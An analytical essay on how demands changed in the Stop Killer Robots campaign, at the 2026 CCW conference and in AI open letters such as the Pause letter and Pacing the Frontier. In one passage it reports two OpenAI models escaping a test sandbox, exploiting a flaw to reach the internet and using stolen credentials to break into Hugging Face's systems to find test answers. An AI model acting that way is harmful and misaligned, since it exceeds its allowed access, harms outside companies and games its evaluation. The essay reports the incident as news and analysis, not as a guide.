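The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, formed in October 2012 and went public the following April. Roboticists and other scientists had a seat on its first steering committee through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Pugwash also had one, but humanitarian organisations led the campaign. Technologists also wrote their own letters on military AI, in which they did not always ask for what the campaign wanted.

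### Why the campaign began with a ban

The political scientist Charli Carpenter asked in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* why humanitarian organisations avoided killer robots for so long, then joined readily once Human Rights Watch took the lead. Oddly, they also campaigned against a weapon nobody had built rather than drones, which already worried the public. Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* attributes much of this to relations between organisations. A few well-connected ones vet new issues, and the rest follow their lead.

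Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2012 that Human Rights Watch's first full report on killer robots showed far more commitment than a press release would have. The report also distinguished killer robots from drones, which earlier critics had tended to treat as the same thing.

Most of the principal spokespeople for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had worked on the treaties banning landmines or cluster munitions (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2013). One of them, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, told Global Issues that the campaign was also looking at the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned those weapons before any army fielded them (*Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines*, 2013). The strength of the campaign's first demand therefore owed at least as much to the campaigners'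 experience as to the engineers' estimates of the danger.

The laser precedent was partly misleading because armies that already had lethal weapons had little use for blinding ones, so no country whose support was essential had a strong reason to object. Several governments, by contrast, were already investing in autonomous weapons.

### What changed in the campaign's demand

In 2013 the campaign wanted "a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" that would stop anyone from developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, still described its aim that way in a March 2018 article for Human Rights Watch (2018). In November 2019 the campaign proposed a treaty that would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. For a while both versions were in use. Human Rights Watch (2020) called regulation through a new treaty the most effective approach, but ended the same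 article by urging readers to "demand a ban treaty now".

The new proposal relied on the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36, a founding member, had introduced in 2013. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), it is widely understood to require technology that is understandable, predictable, and limited in space and time. The phrase is useful in diplomacy partly because governments can support it before they agree on how much control is enough.

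In its 2021 guide, the campaign proposed prohibiting weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, such as those with no limit on where or how long they operate. It also proposed prohibiting all autonomous weapons that target people. Others would be legal, subject to rules that keep them under human control. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a very similar position. It wanted states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people. For the rest, it wanted states to limit the targets, duration, area and situations of use, and to require that a human be able to supervise and intervene.

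Whether this change was moderation depends on what the ban proposed in 2013 covered. In its launch statement, the campaign opposed weapons that select and attack targets "without any human intervention", which would include much of what its later position permits. But it also described its concern as weapons that operate without human supervision, a narrower category. Four hypothetical weapons illustrate the difference.

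| Invented weapon | 2013 statement | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that roams for weeks and can change its own type of target | Ban | Prohibit |
| A drone that attacks any tank it finds in one valley within an hour | Ban, if read literally | Regulate |
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches | Unclear | Regulate |
| A sentry gun that fires at people while a guard watches | Unclear | Prohibit |

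Stop Killer Robots made a real concession on the tank-hunting drone, but it now forbids the sentry gun more clearly than before. On its current policy page, the campaign says it sometimes calls uncontrollable systems "fully autonomous weapons". If the phrase always meant that, the campaign has kept its original ban and added to it. The change looks more like a trade than a retreat, because on the demand scale the campaign went from level 5 for one loosely defined class to level 5 for two classes and level 3 for everything else. It asked for a binding treaty throughout.

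In *Passing the Baton*, a farewell article published by Stop Killer Robots, Wareham recalls that the founders agreed in 2012 to work both to ban fully autonomous weapons and to establish the principle of human control. This supports the view that little changed, although Wareham wrote it after human control had become the official policy. The launch statement is better evidence because it already called human control "essential".

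The public petition no longer mentions a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Sign our petition* asks leaders to negotiate new law that would keep force under human control and "prohibit machines that target people". In November 2026, however, the website menu on the campaign's page *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* still advertised the petition with the old slogan, inviting visitors to support "a treaty banning killer robots". The same menu described the campaign's policy position as a call for law to ensure human control.

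### Why the demand changed

Growth does not explain the change well. The campaign had more than 180 member organisations in 2021 and has more than 300 now, but its position has stayed the same. Access to government does not explain the change well either, unless its effect was slow. About six months after the launch, states agreed to hold talks (Human Rights Watch, 2017), but the campaign kept asking for a simple ban for another six years.

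A better explanation is that the simple ban was hard to draft. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers and concluded that it had borrowed a strategy that did not suit autonomous weapons. Inspectors can find and count landmines, but autonomy is a function that software can add to many kinds of weapon, and two otherwise identical drones may differ in whether a person approved the shot. Rosert and Sauer therefore thought that states could not ban autonomous weapons as a category and should instead require human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target.

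Their article cannot have prompted the campaign's new proposal, which came several months earlier, but Sauer belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and the argument was already familiar in those circles. If the argument did persuade the campaign, the campaigners seem to have learned that their remedy was badly specified while remaining just as worried, unlike the biologists working on recombinant DNA, who came to think the danger was smaller. Only the campaign's internal papers could show whether some members also hoped that governments would accept a more complicated demand more easily.

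### What the technologists asked for

Researchers and technology workers made their own demands, of governments or of their employers.

| Date | Signers | Addressee | Demand | Level | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | AI and robotics researchers | None named | A ban | 5 | Offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| August 2017 | Founders of AI and robotics companies | CCW governments | Find ways to prevent an arms race | 3 at most | Autonomous weapons |
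| April 2018 | Google employees | Google's chief executive | Leave a Pentagon project and never build warfare technology | 5 | All military technology at one company |
| July 2018 | Companies and researchers | Themselves and governments | Take no part, and create laws against the weapons | 5 | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| February 2026 | Google and OpenAI employees | Their employers | Refuse two uses | 5 | Domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |

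Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, reports that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed the 2015 letter, which warned of a military AI arms race. The letter asked only for a ban on "offensive" weapons "beyond meaningful human control", so the researchers had adopted a narrower demand four years before the campaign did. Newspapers reported the founders' letter of 2017 as a call for a ban, but it was vaguer, asking governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Business founders may have been warier than academics of asking for a specific law. They may also have been more tactful because they were addressing diplomats who were about to start formal talks. The two letters had mostly different signatories, so the weaker wording of the second does not show that anyone had softened their demands.

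The signers of the 2018 pledge promised to restrict their own conduct, which is usually harder than asking someone else to act. But most of the companies that signed gave up little because they did not make weapons. A more surprising supporter of a strong demand was a German industry association whose members included the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. According to Human Rights Watch, the association asked the German government in 2019 to work for a treaty banning killer robots.

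Google's employees had more leverage over their employer than researchers had over governments. In 2018 thousands of them objected to Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Google let the contract expire and published principles limiting what it would do with AI. In February 2025, however, Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

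A year later, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon had called their rival Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the signers urged their own companies to refuse too. The 2018 letter had opposed all work on warfare technology, so the employees' demand at Google had narrowed considerably. But after eight years of staff turnover, this may be because different people signed, not because the same people moderated their views. The narrower demand also had an advantage the older one lacked, since a competitor had already accepted the same limits and been punished for it.

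### The CCW conference of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026 most governments said they wanted to negotiate. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to ask the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

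Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, to end with a draft protocol. A Peruvian ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, extended the deadline to 2028. Stop Killer Robots insisted on a one-year timeline and said in advance that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources".

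The Review Conference opened on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates met informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

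The supporters of a treaty then gave up one word after another. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports the successive proposals.

| When | Main wording |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then a partly binding instrument presumed to become a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
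| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The meeting was closed, and Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome. But a Brazilian diplomat independently told Politico that the countries seeking rules had softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. News agencies and the Swiss presidency agree on the result. According to Jurist, an expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

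The new mandate is still slightly stronger than the one from 2023, which required the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, not the instrument itself. Switzerland called it a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Governments weakened the mandate without either organization lowering its own demand during the week.

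### Did softening bring states in?

More states support new law now than when the campaign wanted a simple ban. By 2020, 30 countries had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. During the 2026 conference, the campaign counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. States can be open to an unspecified instrument much more easily than they can endorse a ban, so part of the increase comes from counting a weaker commitment. Armies had also begun to use more autonomous drones by then, which could have alarmed governments whatever the campaign asked for.

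The size of the majority depends heavily on the wording. In October 2022, 70 states expressed "serious concerns" about autonomous weapons in a joint statement. The United States was among them (Human Rights Watch, 2022), although it opposed negotiating a treaty. In 2026, 163 governments voted for an "instrument" that might not be binding, while only about a dozen supported a one-year deadline for a protocol. These counts come from different forums and measure different things, but the pattern resembles that of the invented open letter, whose drafters gained signatures by asking for less.

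The most important holdouts have hardly changed their positions. In November 2018, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States said they would not support treaty negotiations (Amnesty International Canada's *Public opposition to killer robots grows*). All four still resisted binding rules in 2026, although the campaign had by then accepted regulation for many weapons. Its softer demands may have helped persuade governments in the middle, some of which wanted to keep missile defences or other weapons that already choose targets automatically. They did little to persuade the governments whose consent the CCW needed.

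The last night in Geneva is a better test of the same question, because the concessions came within hours of each other and the holdouts stayed the same. Russia still objected at 2:00, when the text no longer promised a treaty. It gave way only after the others had removed "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions. Løvold heard that the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the concessions made before "negotiate" was removed could not have won it over. Together, the concessions secured an agreement to keep talking. Whether that is worth more than an open failure depends on whether the next talks produce anything and whether supporters would have used a failure as a reason to leave.

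### Humanitarian, legal and security arguments

The campaign has made several kinds of argument from the beginning. In its launch statement, it argued that machines could not make the judgments that the laws of war require, that nobody would clearly be responsible for their mistakes, and that the machines could start an arms race and make wars easier to begin. Later texts put more emphasis on dignity and bias. The petition objects to reducing people to "objects, stereotypes, and data points".

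A humanitarian argument about accuracy worked against landmines, which cannot tell a soldier from a child. Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* warns that the same argument may fail against autonomous weapons because their accuracy can improve. If a soldier mistook a civilian for a fighter once in 20 cases and a robot did so once in 50, the argument would favour the robot. The paper recommends putting human dignity first, because the objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill holds however accurate the machine becomes. Dignity also fits the campaign's prohibition on targeting people better than accuracy does, although it applies less to drones that target tanks.

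Legal arguments suited a convention on the laws of war, but they made it easy for opponents to answer that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. India, Russia and the United States were already saying this in 2021, and Russia repeated it in 2026. Supporters replied that the people who wrote those laws had not imagined machines choosing targets. The draft mandate then became a discussion of how to "clarify" or "codify" current law, with new rules only "where necessary".

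Security arguments can attract governments that humanitarian arguments do not, but fear of an arms race also gives governments a reason to stay ahead in it. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference. Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that the military value of these weapons makes them hard to give up when arms control in general is doing badly.

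Humanitarian arguments have probably done most to hold the majority together. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, which helped lead the push for a protocol, had also sponsored the negotiations for a nuclear ban on humanitarian grounds. But these governments were already sympathetic, so their support does not show that the arguments changed their minds. Public opinion is not decisive. In a December 2018 poll for the campaign, 59 per cent of Russian respondents and 52 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, while both governments were blocking a treaty.

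### Leaving the consensus forum

Earlier disarmament campaigns responded to vetoes by moving negotiations to other forums. After a CCW conference restricted landmines in 1996 but did not ban them, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a full ban, which they signed in Ottawa the next year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, and a treaty followed in 2008. Supporters of a nuclear ban used the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, and 122 states adopted the treaty in 2017.

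All three treaties are at level 5. Negotiators made some concessions on scope even though no country had a veto. The cluster munitions treaty exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions and allows members to fight alongside countries that use the banned kind. The main drawback was limited membership, as the United States, Russia and China joined none of the three.

A treaty can affect countries that don't join it. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for at least two decades after the Ottawa landmine treaty, although in 2024 it decided to send some to Ukraine. But a treaty can also be fragile when major powers stay out. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have withdrawn from the Ottawa treaty because of the threat from Russia, which never joined. Campaigners interviewed for the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian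 Disarmament* (2026) want to adapt their messages and tactics to these conditions while keeping their principles.

The campaign against killer robots has stayed in the CCW much longer than its predecessors did. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left after one failed effort, while this one stayed for two rounds of review conferences, partly because of the pandemic. The 2026 conference was the third. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) had already recommended leaving, either for independent talks or for the General Assembly.

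After the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged dissatisfied states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". The institute, which had organised the 2015 letter, called for binding rules in the new statement but did not use the word "ban".

Leaving the CCW would remove the Russian and American veto, and supporters could then restore the prohibitions they gave up in Geneva. The resulting treaty would do most to restrain smaller armies and limit the spread of cheap weapons, and least to restrain the countries with the largest programmes. It is unclear how many governments would follow. The 163 votes in October were for negotiations inside the CCW, and a government that supports talks its allies can block may not support talks those allies don't attend.

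## Open letters on AI, 2023 to 2026: what was asked and who signed

The best-known open letters on AI have come from several groups of organisers, with different signers and purposes, so a letter with weaker demands than an earlier one does not necessarily mean that anyone has moderated their position. By contrast, one group of organisers has run the campaign against killer robots for more than a decade. The letters are still easier to compare than a campaign's changing slogans, because their texts are short and fixed and their lists of signers are mostly public.

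### Seven texts

The series begins with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the Pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement two months later. In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. Its signers wanted governments to agree on things AI must never do or be used for. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement followed in October, and an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily said it echoed the letter at the UN.

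| Text | Organiser | Request | Level | Scope | Signatures | Heads of frontier companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" | 4 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 | None from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction "a global priority" | 0 | AI in general | Hundreds | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
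| AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Three research and policy groups | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | 5 | Some uses and behaviours, not yet chosen | More than 200 at launch | None, but a co-founder of OpenAI |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold | 5 | Superintelligence | 134,015 | None |
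| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute and allies | The same prohibition, with off-switches and independent oversight | 5, with some 3 | Superintelligence, and powerful AI generally | More than 40 organisations | None |
| We Must Act Now, July 2026 | Four economists | "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" | 1 | Economic effects | Nearly 2,000 | A co-founder of Anthropic |
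| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | 1 | Automated AI development | 1,324 | Anthropic |

In date order, the levels are 4, 0, 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. Comparing only the Pause letter and the extinction statement would suggest that demands collapsed, while stopping in March 2026 would suggest that they grew stricter.

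The signature counts are not directly comparable because anyone could sign the Pause letter or the superintelligence statement, but only employees of AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*. Sources also give different counts for the superintelligence statement. One copy of its website shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's main site shows 134,015, probably because that count is more recent.

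"We Must Act Now" is the hardest text to code. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it to warn of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories within days. In the text reproduced in the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the signatories ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to understand the economics of AI and to build guardrails, which they do not describe. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported this as a call for stronger regulation. Level 1 seems fairer, since a government could comply by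 funding research and setting up an institute. Korinek said that economists were "driving in the fog" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026), which is a good reason not to ask for anything more specific.

The Red Lines call has the opposite problem. It ranks high in level and legal force because it asks for enforceable prohibitions, but it is imprecise because it leaves governments to decide what to prohibit. Signers worried about AI in nuclear command and signers worried about mass surveillance can each imagine their own list of prohibitions. The phrase "meaningful human control" served a similar purpose in the talks on autonomous weapons.

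### The same organiser, up and down

The Future of Life Institute organised enough of these texts to be tracked separately. Its requests weakened for about a year after the Pause letter, then strengthened to a prohibition. Two of its open letters are not in the table. In October 2023, it and the youth group Encode Justice called for three American policies under the title "AI Licensing for a Better Future", which is about level 3. In February 2024, it joined The Elders, a group of retired world leaders, in asking decision-makers to address several threats to humanity, including ungoverned AI, which is level 1 at most.

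The Pause letter already contained many weaker demands, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, outside audits, and liability for harm caused by AI. A licensing campaign seven months later took up the part of that programme that a legislature could enact. The institute also wrote with different partners each time. For both reasons, the early changes in its demands should not be read as a surrender followed by a recovery.

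The declaration of March 2026 is a better test of how a coalition's breadth affects its demands. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, presented it as the work of conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The endorsers listed on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the protest group Pause AI. The text, which Ekō reproduces in *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), repeats the prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word and adds that nobody should design AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. The coalition therefore broadened its demands without weakening them, even as its membership became more varied.

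None of these groups trains frontier models, so they would lose little under the prohibition. Unions and churches may bring quite different politics to a coalition without being reluctant about its main demand. If broadening a coalition moderates its demands, the cause is probably the addition of members who would lose something if those demands were met.

The institute did not soften after *Pacing the Frontier* either. In September 2026, its co-founder Anthony Aguirre welcomed calls for pacing but said the situation required practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). Four days later, in response to a joint statement by heads of state, its policy director Mark Brakel demanded immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors (*We must pressure AI companies*,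 2026).

### Did the Pause letter's signers want a pause?

The Pause letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. It asked them to make the pause verifiable by outsiders and to use the time to write shared safety rules. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. No leading company paused, as the journalist Greg Otto noted in 2025, and no government imposed a moratorium.

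The lack of a pause was a failure only if the signers expected one. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred or so signers for their 2023 study *Why They're Worried*. Relatively few of those who replied were mainly concerned about human extinction. Many did not believe a six-month pause would happen, or that it would achieve much if it did. They had signed because the race between Google, Microsoft and OpenAI alarmed them, or because they hoped a dramatic request would start a public argument and bring regulation closer.

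The study is small, and early signers who agreed to be interviewed may differ from the other 30,000. The interviewees also approved the account of their views, which should have prevented misquotation but allowed them to adjust their stated reasons after it was clear that no pause had happened. Still, the organisers said much the same at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign, and "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent". The institute expected the governance measures to take longer than six months and hoped the proposed pause would "help channel the political will" for them.

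The demand in 2023 was stronger than many of its signers expected or even wanted, while some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted much more than its text requested. Opinion among technologists may therefore have changed little, or moved toward stronger demands, although a historian who had only the two texts would see a drop from level 4 to level 1 and infer a large change.

### Who signed more than once

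The names suggest two groups of signers with little overlap. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the prominent researchers who signed the 2023 and 2025 texts, and the company heads are easy to trace.

| Signer | Pause (level 4) | Extinction (0) | Superintelligence (5) | Pacing (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
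| Geoffrey Hinton, researcher | No | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple | Yes | No | Yes | Not eligible |
| Elon Musk, head of several companies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | No | Yes | No | No, but OpenAI endorsed it |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Bengio and Wozniak asked for a temporary halt in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025. Amodei signed a text with no demands in 2023 and one calling for preparation in 2026. Each of the three asked for more in his last text than in his first. Demands across the whole series appear to weaken at the end only because the later texts came from the group that had always asked for less.

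OpenAI's wording shows that its position on timing changed little. Early in 2023 it wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of computing power. The Pause letter quotes this and replies, "That point is now." When OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* more than three years later, in a message that Mowshowitz reprints, it said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI never supported the Pause letter's demand, so its later position was not a retreat from that demand.

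A few people signed both a strong text and a weak one. Victoria Krakovna, a Google researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, signed the Pause letter and appears in akrolsmir's copy of the 2026 list. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI signed the Red Lines call and, ten months later, *Pacing the Frontier*. These are the most likely cases of moderation, but signing a request for tools does not withdraw an earlier request for a halt or a ban, since an international prohibition also requires a way to check that other countries are observing it.

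The extinction statement and the Pause letter are the nearest thing to a comparison of two demands put to the same people. They appeared two months apart, and the heads of the three leading laboratories signed only the extinction statement, which contained no request for action. The absence of a request, especially one aimed at their own training runs, explains their choice better than the severity of the danger does. The website *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the extinction statement put more emphasis on existential risk, so executives put off by severity should have preferred the Pause letter.

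DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* quotes the Center for AI Safety's stated purpose, which was to make it easier to voice concern about severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. The lack of a restriction in its statement therefore does not mean that the Center had tried for one and failed. People have common knowledge when they believe something and know that the others believe it too. The organisers of the superintelligence statement used the same phrase about opposition to a race, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, used it when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Three coalitions thus gave the same reason for publishing texts at levels 0, 5 and 1.

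### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of AI companies had written to the public before. In June 2024, The Hill reported, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbade criticism over risks. Six signed anonymously. Their demand was roughly level 2, since it concerned disclosure, and the companies had an obvious reason to refuse it. *Pacing the Frontier* made a weaker demand of someone else, and two of the companies supported it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed both.

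The 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, consists of two short paragraphs and a request. The signers say that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They add that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They do not say what tools they want, who would decide to use them, or what evidence would justify that decision.

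A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a serious security incident. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, the newly launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model kept for research, broke out of an isolated test environment. They found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs.

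The incident probably helped attract signatures, but it is unlikely to have prompted the request. Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and had argued that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately. A letter that so many employees of rival companies could sign must also have taken more than a week to negotiate. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter was partly a company text as well as a staff petition.

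The number of signers rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by 2 August. Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Open letters about AI development*, that the signers included Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The researcher Andrew Trask calculated the share of each company's employees who had signed by the evening of 28 July.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
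|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signers by searching for company names on the website and took employee numbers from LinkedIn. The Google figure probably overstates support at DeepMind, because the signers include people from Google Cloud and other divisions, while the employee count of 10,219 is far too low to cover all of Google. The other 96 per cent of the combined staff did not necessarily disagree with the letter. Many work in sales or support, and some may not have heard of it or may have thought it too weak. Mowshowitz observes that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed, and that xAI, Musk's AI company, was conspicuously absent.

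Almost half the signatures came from Anthropic, which officially endorsed the text and whose chief executive signed it. Employees risk little by agreeing with a position their company has taken. Signing was less comfortable at Meta, which had 62 signers on the first day. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

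People with very different views signed the text, as their comments show. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid of all paths" without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now. But Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Dawn Song of Meta called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.

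These signers' demands ranged from level 1 to level 4 or 5 on the demand scale. Only about one signer in 16 left a comment, and those with strong views were probably more likely to do so, so the average demand is unknown. But these signers could all support the request for tools, while at least Hadfield and Song would not have signed a request for an immediate slowdown.

### Mowshowitz and Soares

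The most detailed argument about the letter is between two people who both think AI may kill everyone. Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and placed it on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other text could have said more without losing important signers. He particularly admired its distinction between preparing to intervene and intervening now, and its use of "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop".

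Nate Soares, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes at length, judged the letter by what an honest expert would tell the public and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". The letter opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future, but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares thought this a strange way to report a disagreement over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. He also objected that promising "security measures" and stronger "oversight" suggests ordinary methods would work on machines far more capable than their overseers. Where the letter speaks of buying time, he would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

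Mowshowitz conceded much of this. He preferred Soares's sentence, and thought that a writer who had already hedged with "may need" should be able to use the word "stop". But he believed the letter would have lost many signatures if it had used that word. They also disagreed about a clause that says the effort would build on existing work to monitor new models. Soares read it as a pretence that the companies had matters under control, while Mowshowitz read it as a way to sell the idea to the White House by attaching it to an existing policy.

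Soares's sentence would not have changed how much was being asked, because the request would still have been to prepare an option to stop, not to stop. The disagreement was over the diagnosis and how plainly to name the most drastic use of the tools. This slightly weakens Mowshowitz's defence. Company heads signed a sentence about extinction in 2023, so grim language alone does not deter them. It may deter them when it accompanies a request to the government, because officials could then ask why the companies are continuing.

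Some evidence supports Mowshowitz's view. One OpenAI employee who opposed stopping said this was the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". These people might well have refused to sign Soares's version. But nobody has published the rejected drafts or a list of those who declined to sign, so the claim that the letter was as strong as it could be is only a plausible guess.

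The policy analyst Tim Fist pointed out another problem with the letter's vagueness. The letter neither specifies an intervention nor gives lawmakers much evidence that one is necessary. Fist suggested starting with the government's ability to monitor AI development and better enforcement of chip export controls. Mowshowitz thought that including such details would have been a serious mistake, but agreed that somebody now had to work them out.

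### Distraction, self-interest and China

The earliest critics of the Pause letter included people it cited. Its first footnote refers to a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, the four objected that talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from harm companies were already doing through biased systems, exploited workers and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose what data they used and to answer for the results.

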